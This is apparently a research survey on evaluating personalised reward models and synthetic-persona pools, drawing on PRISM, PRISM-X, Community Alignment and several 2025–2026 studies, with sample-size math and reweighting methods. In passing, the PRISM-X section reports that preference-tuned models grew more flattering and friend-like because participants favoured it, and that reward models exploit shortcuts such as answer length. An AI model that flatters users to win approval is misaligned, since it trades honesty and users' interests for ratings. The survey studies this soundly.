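In PRISM, the strongest predictor of a user's preference was which language models had written the two answers. The reward model wasn't told which models these were, but it learned to recognise their styles and favour the ones people usually liked. It did well on new users who shared the usual taste. When a user preferred an answer from an unpopular model, it mostly got the pair wrong unless it had seen that pair in training. A reward model can therefore get much of its score on held-out people by learning which of 21 chatbots from 2023 were popular, which doesn't help it compare two answers from one current assistant.

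The shortcut in Community Alignment is different, because all its answers come from one model and there are no rival styles to recognise. The reward models did much worse on held-out users who had at most finished secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the rest in English proficiency or choice of topics. However, almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which Zhang and colleagues ran to find less educated participants. The reward models had apparently memorised something about that wave.

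Verhoeven and colleagues recommend test data that is very different from the training data, such as data from whole groups of users or whole response models held out of training. With PRISM, a developer could train on answers from 16 models and test on answers from the other five. The reward models' scores also depended heavily on answer length, so it makes sense to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the person preferred the shorter answer.

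A reward model trained only on synthetic users avoids some of these leaks, because its training data contains no real person's feedback. But prompts can still leak. PERSONA takes its prompts from PRISM, so a developer who trains on PERSONA and tests on PRISM would be testing on familiar questions. The labelling model may also have been trained on the test data, since these datasets are public. Ryan and colleagues suspect this of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which did unusually well on Chatbot Arena without any information about the user.

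### Scoring averages, individuals and groups

Suppose ten people judge the same two answers, and seven prefer A. A pooled reward model that scores A higher is 100% accurate at predicting the average preference on this prompt, but 70% accurate at predicting individual choices. A user-conditioned model could in principle predict all ten choices correctly. Reporting a single accuracy hides whether a reward model is good at predicting average preferences or individual ones.

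Testing whether a reward model predicts average preference requires prompts that many people have judged, such as the 2,582 in Community Alignment. A developer can check which answer wins and also compare the share of people the model predicts will choose each answer with the share who did. This comparison catches wrong proportions in the persona pool even when the error is too small to reverse a ranking. For example, a model trained on personas split 90/10 between two answers will pick the right winner for a population split 60/40 the same way, but its predicted share will be 30 points off.

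For individual preference, a developer can do the following for each held-out person:

1. Give the user-conditioned model a few of the person's choices and have it predict the rest.
2. Score a pooled model on exactly the same predictions.
3. Repeat the first step with a few choices from somebody else.

The gain over the pooled model measures the value of personalisation. The third step checks that the gain comes from the person's own choices, because examples of any kind in the prompt may improve a model. Averaging over people rather than pairs stops the most active participants from dominating the result.

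Results by group matter because overall accuracy can hide a large failure in one group. Suppose 14% of the test users have little schooling, and the reward model is right 60% of the time for them and 72% for everyone else. Overall accuracy would be 70.3%, only slightly below the 72% for everyone else. However, results for small groups are imprecise. PRISM's 50 participants from the Middle East would contribute about 950 comparisons at the median rate per person. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, a measured accuracy of 65% could be off by five points either way.

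### How good could a perfect predictor be?

People are not fully consistent in their preferences, so no reward model can predict them with 100% accuracy. The best possible score is called the noise ceiling. A score of 65% is close to the limit if the ceiling is 70%, but well below it if the ceiling is 90%.

The direct way to estimate it is to show people some of the same pairs twice. Say that someone picks answer A with probability $p$ each time they see a pair. The best predictor always guesses the likelier answer and is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. The chance that two picks agree is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is usually smaller. If the average repeat agreement is $c$, then

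$$c \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2c - 1}}{2}$$

If people make the same pick 75% of the time when they see a pair again, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is between 75% and 85%. It is 75% if people are certain about half of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, and 85% if they are equally unsure about every pair. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first pick and that their tastes don't change before the second.

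A pooled model has a lower ceiling, because at best it sides with the majority on every pair. We can estimate this ceiling from prompts with ten judges, but the majority's share among those judges overstates it. Ten people drawn from an evenly divided population will show a majority of 62% on average, just by chance. A fairer method is to predict each person's pick from the majority of the other nine. This slightly understates the ceiling, because nine people are an imperfect guide to the population, so the ceiling lies between the two figures.

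PRISM participants rated each answer once, so we can't measure how consistently they would rate the same answer again, and it is unclear how close current reward models are to the limit this sets on their accuracy. On the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench, pooled models' accuracy was 61.7% with 3 billion parameters, 64.3% with 8 billion and 63.5% with 70 billion. This could mean that pooled models are near their ceiling or that the training data is limiting them. FSPO's 82.8% on PRISM is far higher. If it holds up under a strict split by person, the ceiling for user-conditioned models must be well above the apparent ceiling for pooled models.

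### The same experiment with people and with simulated users

Developers could avoid all this by having simulated users grade the reward model as well. *PRISM-X* provides the best evidence on whether that works, because it ran the same experiment with people and then with simulated versions of them.

The researchers invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 took part. Each person chatted with four models without knowing which was which:

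- an untuned Llama 3.1 8B,
- the same model after pooled preference tuning with DPO on PRISM,
- a personalised version, which also learned a short code for each participant from their 2023 ratings,
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

Participants completed the task four times, once for each of PRISM's three kinds of topic and once for a new one, their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they typed one opening prompt, saw four answers and picked the best. They then talked to the models for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated them from 0 to 100.

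| Model | Chosen as best opening answer | Rating compared with the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Tuning on pooled feedback from a diverse set of real people accounted for three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Adapting to the individual added 1.46 points on the 100-point scale. That difference was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the final rankings. Tuning also kept its advantage on the new topic.

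FSPO's human study lacked this comparison. The result makes it more plausible that general improvement explains much of FSPO's success with people. It doesn't establish the effect of diversity, because the researchers didn't tune a model on a narrower group. They suggest that PRISM's diversity may have helped the pooled model personalise implicitly, because different people ask about different things and the prompt hints at who is asking. The training data for both tuned models also included the participants' own 2023 ratings, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer to held-out users.

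Some of the improvement came from longer answers. The tuned models' opening answers were about 49 characters longer than the untuned model's, and an extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant lead over the untuned one, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. The tuned models were also more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants favoured both. A reward model that accurately predicts real choices will learn these preferences too, whether or not they are good for people.

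For the simulated half, GPT-4o played each participant, using the person's demographics, description of their values, and account of how an AI should behave. In one version, it ranked the models after reading the four conversations the real person had held. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

| | GPT-4o ranks the person's own conversations | GPT-4o holds its own conversations | Person against themselves |
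|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall scores for the four models | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Agreement with the individual's ranking (Kendall's tau) | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Same favourite model (25% by chance) | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are based on only four models, two of which were clearly better than the other two. When GPT-4o ranked people's own conversations, it reversed the order of the personalised and pooled models. Simulated users can therefore identify a large improvement but may rank similar models in the wrong order, and the difference between reward models trained on 150 and 1,500 personas is likely to be small.

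Kendall's tau measures how often two rankings agree on which of two models is better. Four models make six pairs, and tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by six. A tau of 0.22 means agreement on about 61% of pairs, 0.11 means 56%, and 0.57 means 79%, where 50% is chance. The 0.57 figure is a noise ceiling, which the researchers calculated by turning each person's ratings into a ranking and comparing that with the ranking the person gave in the same session. Asking people again weeks later would probably give a lower figure.

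These results come close to measuring label fidelity directly, which the PERSONA check with imitators could not do. GPT-4o recovered some of each person's preferences, but well under half of what the person's own consistency would allow. Ryan and colleagues found much the same for pairs: Llama models that judged PRISM pairs using the real person's demographics predicted 54–55% of that person's choices. The researchers had filtered the data to leave only hard pairs, so fidelity on ordinary ones may be higher. Adding examples of the person's past choices raised the figure to 57.8% for the largest model, a modest gain but larger than any from demographics.

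GPT-4o was also very sensitive to order. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the model it saw first as best 44.9% of the time and the one it saw last 7.2% of the time. People picked each of the four screen positions between 23% and 29% of the time. The researchers randomised the order, which stops the bias from favouring one model, but the labels are still partly noise. Singh and colleagues' filter for order effects removes more of that noise.

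Simulated users also varied far less than people in what they talked about. The researchers embedded each user's messages and measured the distance between every pair of users on the same kind of topic. Simulated users were much closer together on all four kinds, most of all on emotional wellbeing. They tended to bring up remote work or universal basic income, while real participants asked about abortion, immigration and recent news. This doesn't measure how much personas differ in their choices, but the narrow range of subjects still matters for training data, because a reward model doesn't learn what people prefer on subjects that no synthetic user raises.

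The researchers warn that their simulator was GPT-4o with plain persona prompts, a common but fairly naive method, and that their results don't show the limit of what simulation can do. Other groups have trained simulators on human behaviour, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A better simulator would still need the same comparison, since the individual rankings here were poor despite a correlation of 0.98.

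### How many people a comparison needs

FSPO won 68% of its comparisons with an untuned model. Suppose a version trained on many more personas would win 71%, and a developer wants to detect that difference by showing each version to a separate group of people. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of independent judgments needed for each group is

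$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4235}{0.0009} \approx 3{,}700$$

where $p_1 = 0.68$, $p_2 = 0.71$, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two parts of the standard.

One person's judgments aren't independent, because somebody who likes the untuned model's style will keep choosing it. This multiplies the number of judgments needed by $1 + (m-1)r$, the same factor that limited the effective number of personas, where $m$ is the number of judgments per person and $r$ is the correlation between them. With 11 judgments per person, as in FSPO's study, and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2. Each group then needs about 7,400 judgments, or about 670 people. With 50 people per group, the developer could reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more.

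A paired design needs far fewer people. Every participant judges both versions against the same untuned answer to the same prompt, and the developer analyses the difference between the two results. A person's general liking for the untuned model affects both results equally and cancels out. So does anything unusual about the prompt. If the two results on a prompt have correlation $\rho$, the bracket in the formula becomes

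$$p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

and the requirement falls as $\rho$ rises.

| Design | People in total | Judgments in total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | about 1,340 | about 14,800 |
| Paired, $\rho = 0.1$ | about 300 | about 6,600 |
| Paired, $\rho = 0.3$ | about 235 | about 5,200 |
| Paired, $\rho = 0.5$ | about 170 | about 3,700 |

The paired rows assume 11 prompts per person, with two judgments on each. They also assume that people don't differ much in which of the two versions they prefer. If they do, the differences are correlated within a person, and even a correlation of 0.05 raises the numbers by half.

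Participants could also compare the two versions directly, as participants did in *PRISM-X*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 68% and 71% against a common opponent imply that the better version wins 53.5% of direct comparisons. Detecting that difference takes about 1,600 independent judgments, or about 285 people making 11 judgments each with the same correlation of 0.1. This design needs the fewest judgments, but it doesn't show how far either version improves on the untuned model.

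Every reward model can score the same recorded choices, so comparisons between models are paired, which makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose one reward model is right on 64% of pairs and another on 65%, and they disagree on a fifth of the pairs. Detecting this difference takes about 16,000 independent pairs, or about 28,000 if the differences in correctness between the models have a correlation of 0.02 within a person. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs. A developer could therefore train reward models on different numbers of personas, keep the amount of synthetic data fixed, and detect a one-point difference in accuracy on real people's choices without recruiting anyone.

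## Experiments that vary the number or the source of personas

A direct test of persona diversity would hold the amount of data fixed and change only the personas. For example, a developer could train three reward models on 60,000 preference pairs each, the first with 60 personas and 1,000 pairs per persona, the second with 600 personas and 100 pairs each, and the third with 6,000 personas and 10 pairs each. To test persona spread, the developer would keep 600 personas and compare a pool that mostly agrees with one that often disagrees. The developer would then test how well each reward model predicts the choices of held-out real people.

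PRISM could supply real users to test on. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) dropped PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations and split the remaining 1,287 into equal halves, treating one half as known users and the other as new ones. All 1,287 would be new to a reward model trained only on personas.

The total has to stay fixed because extra pairs also reduce error. Suppose a pooled model is learning how often people choose the shorter of two answers, from $N$ personas who supply $T$ pairs in total. The variance of its estimate is

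$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{T}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is how much the rate differs between personas and $\sigma_w^2$ is the randomness in a single choice. If these are 0.05 and 0.2, then with 60,000 pairs the typical error is 2.9 percentage points for 60 personas, 0.9 for 600 and 0.3 for 6,000. If every new persona also brings new pairs, both terms shrink together.

No published experiment appears to meet all of these conditions, and there doesn't seem to be a null result either. One reason is that researchers usually evaluate personalisation methods on simulated users, as *PRISM-X* points out. Some simulated users aren't personas. In one set of experiments in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), the held-out users were publicly available reward models.

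Four studies meet some of the conditions. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant on different numbers of personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) also varied the number of personas, but trained a simple predictor of a language model's own choices. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted real users into different numbers of groups. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) compared invented personas with real survey respondents as a source of training data.

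| Study | What varied | Total data fixed? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues | 10 to 1,000 personas | no | simulated users |
| Gilg and colleagues | 1 to 4 personas | yes | a held-out persona of the same model |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | 0 to 125 groups of real users | yes | real users' choices |
| Agarwal and colleagues | invented personas or survey respondents | yes | a language model's scores, compared with a national average |

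Only Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a reward model to judge responses, and they didn't use synthetic personas. None of the four studies varied how much the personas differed from one another while keeping their number fixed.

### Ten, a hundred and a thousand personas

Xuan and colleagues studied proactive assistants, which decide when to offer a reminder or a suggestion. They took 1,000 personas from NVIDIA's US collection and had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each. At points during the week the assistant proposed something, and the simulated user said whether it was welcome, why, and what would have been better. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the resulting examples, about 100,000 in all, to recognise which preferences mattered in a situation and to write the response the persona wanted.

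The training-diversity experiment used 10, 100 or 1,000 personas with 100 activities each, so the training set grew a hundredfold along with the number of personas. Timing scores measured how often the assistant's decision to speak or stay silent matched what the simulated user would accept. Interaction quality was the average of the simulated user's ratings from 0 to 1. Both scores rose between 10 and 100 personas and fell slightly between 100 and 1,000. The assistant's ability to identify the relevant kinds of preference hardly changed.

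The early gain could come from the extra personas or from having ten times as many examples. The flat stretch is easier to interpret because increasing both tenfold brought no improvement. Xuan and colleagues suspect that the later personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data. There may also have been little left to gain, at least on interaction quality, where their trained assistant averaged about 0.92.

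The simulated test users came from the same dataset of 1,000 personas, and the researchers held out activities rather than people. So the assistant trained on all 1,000 had apparently already seen its test users, yet it did no better than the one trained on 100. This makes the plateau more convincing for this simulator, but it is weak evidence about new people.

Changing the language model that played the test users had a much bigger effect:

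| Model playing the users | Timing | Interaction quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, which also made the training data | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.95 |

An assistant can apparently learn to match one simulator's judgments of good timing very well and still differ from another's about half the time. Adding personas played by GPT-4.1 wouldn't fix this mismatch.

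The human study had 34 participants, 29 of them under 35, recruited through university mailing lists and community boards. In the first part, each person saw ten illustrated everyday situations. For each, they saw one response from the personalised assistant and one from a non-personalised baseline, and chose the one that felt more appropriate. They chose the personalised assistant's response 62% of the time.

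"Personalised" is a little misleading here, because the participants hadn't yet given any feedback that the responses could be tailored to. The 62% therefore suggests that the assistant had learned when and how people in general like to be interrupted. In the second part, the assistant adapted to some participants' feedback and stayed the same for others. People with the adaptive version gave higher ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction, but each of the three conditions had only about 11 people, and the researchers treat the result as descriptive. Neither part varied the number of training personas.

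Two other assistants that learned from synthetic users got similar results with real people. FSPO won 68% of its comparisons with an untuned model. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learned a small set of shared scoring functions from role-played users, then estimated each new person's weights from about ten choices. They asked about the pairs of responses where the person's preference was most uncertain. Real people preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. The three studies can't be compared to find a trend, because their baselines, tasks and participants differ and each tested only one pool of synthetic users.

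### One to four personas with the data held fixed

Gilg and colleagues come closest to the right control. They asked whether a language model represents its preferences in the same way whichever persona it plays. They had Gemma 3 27B choose which of two tasks to do, such as a maths problem or a short story, and used the choices to estimate how strongly each persona preferred each task. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict those estimates.

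In one experiment, probes were trained on one to four personas, with the training set fixed at 2,000 tasks, and tested on a persona left out of training. The average correlation between predicted and actual preferences rose from 0.49 with one persona to 0.71 with four. The variance explained therefore rose from about 24% to 50%, a large increase given that each persona contributed fewer tasks as the number of personas rose.

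The researchers also chose personas that differed from one another. They measured the preferences of 15 candidates plus the default assistant, grouped those with similar preferences, and sampled from the groups. The final set includes a mathematician who dislikes anything without a right answer, a slacker who wants whatever takes the least effort, and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. The highest correlation between any two personas was 0.51. Four personas like these probably differ more than four drawn at random from a census-based collection, so the gain may come as much from how different the personas are as from how many there are.

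The choice of persona also mattered. Among probes trained on a single persona, the one trained on the contrarian, who wants the task nobody else would pick, transferred best to other personas, even though it was the worst at predicting its own persona's preferences. The slacker's probe predicted the slacker very well but transferred worst to the other personas. A persona whose choices are easy to predict therefore isn't necessarily a useful one to train on. A test of persona count also needs several random draws at each size, because a lucky choice of personas could otherwise look like an effect of count.

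I would be cautious about expecting a similar rise from 0.49 to 0.71 in reward models. The probe reads the model's internal state while the model plays the new persona, so its input already contains information about that persona, whereas a reward model has to infer a real person's tastes from a few choices. The default assistant's probe even predicted some of the evil persona's preferences (correlation 0.24), although the two personas' preferences were negatively correlated (−0.15).

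Transfer was limited even between personas. The researchers fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B, to be a sadist, instead of only prompting it to act like one. Probes transferred between the default assistant and the fine-tuned sadist with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 typically for prompted personas. This was a single persona on a different model, and each probe was trained on only one persona, so more varied training might have helped. Still, prompted personas seem to share something that the fine-tuned one lacks, and real people may lack it too, since they aren't produced by prompting.

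### Grouping real users

Zhang, Lin and colleagues ask how many kinds of preference are worth distinguishing among real users. Their reward model is a language model that reads three of a user's past choices and writes an analysis of what that person wants from the current question. It then draws up a weighted list of criteria and scores the responses against them. The researchers turned the analyses into embeddings and clustered them into groups called prototypes. Since each analysis concerns one question, the same person's analyses can fall into different groups.

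To score a response for a user, the model makes $m$ attempts from that user's own choices and $n$ from the choices of the most similar users in the same group, then adds the two averages:

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n} s_w^{\text{similar}}$$

With eight of the user's own attempts and four from similar users, accuracy changed with the number of groups as follows (± is the standard error over five runs).

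| Number of groups | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.3 ± 0.6% | 72.7 ± 1.9% |
| 25 | 66.3 ± 0.8% | 73.2 ± 1.7% |
| 50 | 67.5 ± 0.6% | 74.3 ± 1.6% |
| 100 | 67.3 ± 0.7% | 73.7 ± 1.6% |
| 125 | 67.2 ± 0.8% | 73.5 ± 1.7% |

The researchers chose 50 groups and suggest that finer divisions add noise. The drop beyond 50 groups is smaller than the error bars, so the data fit a plateau as well as a peak. On Chatbot Arena, the variation across all group counts is within the error bars.

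The gain from grouping is also smaller than it looks in the table. The row with no groups has the same accuracy as the model scoring each response once, while the other rows average several attempts, which improves accuracy by itself. Eight attempts without similar users reached 65.8% on PRISM, so about 1.7 of the 2.2 points come from adding similar users. On Chatbot Arena, the same comparison gives a gain of 0.7 points from similar users, which is well within the noise.

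Similar users helped only as a supplement to the user's own choices. When the model relied on eight similar users alone, accuracy on PRISM dropped to 57.7%. Combining 16 of the user's own attempts with eight from similar users gave the best result, 68.1%, but increasing the similar users to 16 cut accuracy to 64.6%, worse than using none. The formula gives the two averages equal weight however many users go into them, so accuracy probably fell because the extra users were less similar.

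A person's own choices made a far bigger difference than the number of groups. On Chatbot Arena, the reward model was right 59.8% of the time with one past choice per user and 72.7% with three. The best grouping added 1.6 points to that, including the benefit of averaging.

These groups come from real people's preferences, and the training data stayed the same throughout, so the result doesn't measure the effect of persona count. It's weak evidence that a few dozen kinds of preference capture most of what this reward model can use. It doesn't show that 50 personas are enough, because synthetic personas may not fall into the same groups as real users, and a thousand of them could all fall into three or four.

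### Invented personas against survey answers

Agarwal and colleagues changed where the synthetic users come from. Their source is the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. They took 100 people from each of 20 countries, matched to the country's mix of sex, age and education, and kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do, such as how to weigh family against work. Then, for each person and group of questions:

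1. A language model reads the person's demographics and real survey answers.
2. It writes five questions that such a person might ask an assistant, each with a short response that fits the person's stated values and one that conflicts with them.
3. A further prompt expands both responses to the length an assistant would normally write.

In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety, and the preferred response advises against it. The real respondent never saw either response, so the label may not match the one they would have chosen. But the respondent's own answers determine which response is labeled as preferred, whereas with an invented persona the language model has to predict it. When the researchers checked 50 of these examples by hand, 98% matched the respondent's answers.

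The comparison set used the roughly 1,300 PersonaHub personas that contain the string "india". The same language models generated five preference pairs per persona by the same steps, but without survey answers. Llama 3.1 8B was then tuned with DPO on about 5,000 pairs from each source.

The test used 900 dilemmas, such as whether to compete with coworkers for a promotion. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions. The error is the average distance between these scores and India's scores in GLOBE, a study of middle managers in 62 societies.

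| Training data for India | Synthetic users | Pairs | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | – | – | 1.304 | – |
| PersonaHub personas | about 1,300 | about 5,000 | 1.213 | 7% |
| Survey respondents, random subset of pairs | at most 100 | about 5,000 | 1.069 | 18% |
| Survey respondents, all pairs | 100 | 18,096 | 0.943 | 28% |

Data from 100 real respondents reduced the error more than twice as much as the same amount of data from 1,300 invented personas. Using all the pairs from those respondents reduced it further, much as FSPO improved when each persona supplied more data. On this test, a better source and more data per person both helped more than a larger number of people.

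Some of the advantage in this comparison may come from asking about the right subjects, though. The survey questions concern family, work, religion and politics, which is roughly what GLOBE measures, while the PersonaHub pairs could be about anything the persona suggested. A fairer control would give the personas the same 41 groups of questions and let the language model invent their answers. The string "india" also matches "Indiana" and "Indianapolis", so some of the personas may not be Indian. The comparison also covers only one country.

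The target also differs from individual preference, because an assistant can move closer to the average Indian manager's values without becoming better at predicting what a particular Indian user wants. A pooled reward model would have the same limitation.

The researchers then recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan and asked them which of two responses was more typical of values commonly held in their country. Participants chose the survey-trained model's response over the untuned model's 66% of the time overall. The rate was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result wasn't statistically significant. They chose it over the response of a model tuned on Community Alignment's human choices 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. The researchers picked the 36 dilemmas on which automated scores differed most, so these rates probably overstate the difference on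 ordinary questions.

The participants never compared the survey-trained model with the PersonaHub one, so the evidence that grounded personas work better than invented ones comes entirely from automated evaluation. They also judged which response better matched their own values, but the paper omits those answers because the sample was too small and unrepresentative to estimate national values. Those answers would have been more relevant here than the reported ones, since a reward model has to predict what people want for themselves. One Japanese participant wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony but that they personally care more about individual expression.

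Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether differences in the training data survived training. They tuned separate models for five countries and found that the models' cultural profiles were only 18% as far apart as the countries' own. Training the models to imitate the preferred responses, without DPO, raised this to 30%. Training can therefore lose most of the variation that diverse personas add to the data. A reward model might keep more, since it only has to score responses, not write them, but the researchers trained only assistants.

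### Count against grounding

The studies fit a pattern of diminishing returns. Gilg and colleagues saw large gains up to four personas, Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw none beyond 50 groups, and Xuan and colleagues saw none beyond 100 personas. Personas with correlated errors would produce this pattern, since each new one adds less independent information than the last. My best guess is that, for a single language model and a single recipe, most of the benefit of adding personas comes in the first hundred or so. But the three studies measured quite different things, and none measured what a reward model learns about real people from more personas.

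A plateau may also mean only that the recipe has stopped producing new preferences, as seems to have happened with Xiao and colleagues' personality questionnaires, and not that the pool covers real users. A developer who tests on simulated users from the same recipe can't tell which has happened, because preferences missing from the training pool are also missing from the test users.

The evidence for grounding is limited but mostly consistent. Besides the survey comparison, Suh and colleagues found that a simulator fine-tuned on real people's messages produced a better assistant than a role-playing simulator did. Their experiment varied the source of the simulated user and had people choose the better assistant, so it is closer to the right test than any experiment that varied the number of personas.

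*PersonaForge* (2026), a partial exception, trained agents to use tools by having them talk to simulated users, and compared this with replaying logs of real conversations. Training with simulated users gave a 4.7% higher composite score, with the largest gain in task completion. The replayed users were real, but they couldn't react to what the agent said. Real data may therefore be more useful for shaping synthetic users than for replacing them, at least when the task is a conversation. Simulation loses this advantage when users only choose between two finished responses, because they don't need to react.

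The same project comes close to testing the effect of persona variety. After removing the personas' connected memories, the researchers also removed their flaws and personal traits, and the composite score fell from 78.9% to 78.2%. That drop is small given that one of the score's components has an uncertainty of about 2.5 points either way. The score measures how well agents complete tasks, and variety in users' tastes may matter less for that than for preferences.

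Nobody seems to have varied the number of personas grounded in real survey respondents. Agarwal and colleagues used 100 respondents per country, although the surveys typically had at least 1,200. They could train on 5,000 pairs each time, drawn from 10, 100 or 1,000 Indian respondents, and compare the results with those from the same numbers of invented personas. If real respondents keep adding preferences that a language model wouldn't invent, the gains from adding more of them should shrink more slowly than the gains from adding invented personas.

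## Using a small amount of real preference data to correct synthetic users

A developer with a few hundred real preference pairs has too few to train a good reward model, but may have enough to correct a pool of synthetic users. The four main ways to do this, in order of how much real data they need, are to give some personas more weight, adjust the synthetic labels for their average error, show the language model a few of a real person's choices before it labels, and train on real and synthetic pairs together.

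### Giving some personas more weight

In the earlier example, 60% of real users preferred the concise answer but only 30% of the personas did. To correct this, the developer weights each type of persona by its share among real users divided by its share among personas. Personas that prefer concise answers get a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2, and those that prefer detailed answers get 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57. Training then multiplies the penalty on each pair by the weight of the persona that labelled it, and the pooled model learns the correct score difference of +0.41 instead of −0.85.

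This takes very little real data. A sample of 100 people measures the 60% to within about five points and picks out the right majority about 97% of the time. The cost is precision, because a minority of the personas now has most of the influence. With weights $w_i$, the effective number of personas is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 1,000 personas, with 300 concise ones weighted 2 and the other 700 weighted 0.57, the effective sample size is 1,000²/(300 × 2² + 700 × 0.57²) ≈ 700. If only three of the 1,000 were concise, each would need a weight of 200 and the effective sample size would fall to about eight, and if none were, reweighting could not correct the shortage.

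Reweighting also doesn't correct wrong labels. Suppose the language model picks the detailed answer a quarter of the time when playing concise personas. After reweighting, the concise answer gets 60% × 75% = 45% of the weighted choices, so the reward model ranks the detailed answer first again.

### What the weights should match

Developers rarely know who prefers concise answers, so they often weight by demographics, for which governments publish population counts. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, checked the million Korean Nemotron records that Bae had audited. They divided adults into 204 cells by sex, age group and province, and compared each cell's share of the personas with its share of the population. They also calculated the most that any combination of cells could be over- or under-represented.

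That figure was 1.81 percentage points against the resident register of April 2026 and 0.56 against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The register includes Koreans who live abroad and the census doesn't. The population also ages, and the register's distribution shifted by 1.6 points between January 2025 and April 2026. Whether a persona pool matches "the population" therefore depends on which population the developer means and at what date. For an assistant, the relevant population is its users, and there is no census of them.

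Weighting each combination of sex, age and province to its official share made the match exact. The weights ranged from 0.87 to 1.24 and reduced the effective number of records by only about 0.2%. This weighting works only if every combination contains at least one persona. Raking, which adjusts sex, age and province one at a time until all three totals match, doesn't have that requirement, but it left a mismatch of 0.73 points in the combinations.

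Demographic weights can still miss what drives preferences. Suppose personas over 50 pick the concise answer 35% of the time and younger ones 25%, while real users pick it 60% of the time. However the developer weights the two age groups, the pool's share stays between 25% and 35%. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error.

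A developer can instead select personas so that their answers, taken together, resemble those of real people. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write about 160,000 personas from the posts of Reddit, Twitter and blog users. Models then answered a Big Five questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared the answers with those of a million real people. For each persona, they divided how common its pattern of answers was among people by how common it was among personas, and dropped the 30% of personas with the lowest ratios. From the rest they drew 5,000, favouring personas whose answers were close to those of the real respondents that a matching algorithm had paired them with.

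The table gives the average distance from real answers, so lower is better.

| Persona set | Big Five questionnaire, used for matching | Three other questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaHub | 0.453 | 0.348 |
| Nemotron | 0.417 | 0.441 |
| Social media personas, random draw | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| Social media personas, matched | 0.186 | 0.226 |

Matching reduced the error by 29% on the questionnaire that supplied the target, but by only 5% on the other questionnaires. On these other questionnaires, most of the advantage over existing persona sets came from writing the personas from real posts. Matching also barely improved the correlations between traits, which matter for user-conditioned models.

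Hu and colleagues also found that increasing the number of personas from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered one of their distance measures from 0.19 to 0.15 for matched sets and from 0.24 to 0.22 for random ones. Some of that drop may be an artefact, since such distances tend to be higher for small samples. Either way, matching 1,000 personas lowered the distance more than adding 9,000 random ones did.

In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) had a language model write up to 300 respondents without using demographics, steering it towards attributes that made the answers differ more. They then used regression to weight the respondents so that their combined answers best matched published survey percentages. A penalty in the regression set many weights to zero, leaving only a small group of respondents.

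They tested this on 14 surveys from the Pew Research Center, fitting the weights on 85% of the questions and predicting the rest. The mean squared error was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points on each answer option. The census-based personas from PERSONA had an error of 0.029, or about 17 points, even with the same regression. On one survey, giving all respondents equal weight raised the typical error from 9 points to 18. The results stopped improving at about 170 respondents, which fits the earlier evidence that the first hundred or so personas provide most of the benefit.

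A second test compared the benefits of varied answers and matching demographics. It used synthetic respondents written for the United States, with only their weights refitted to survey answers from Hong Kong. On average, these respondents predicted the remaining Hong Kong answers better than respondents written for Hong Kong, probably because their answers were more varied. The Hong Kong respondents were more often the better predictors on the questions where the two populations differed most. A developer can therefore use a varied pool written for another population, but it may predict poorly on the questions where the target population is distinctive.

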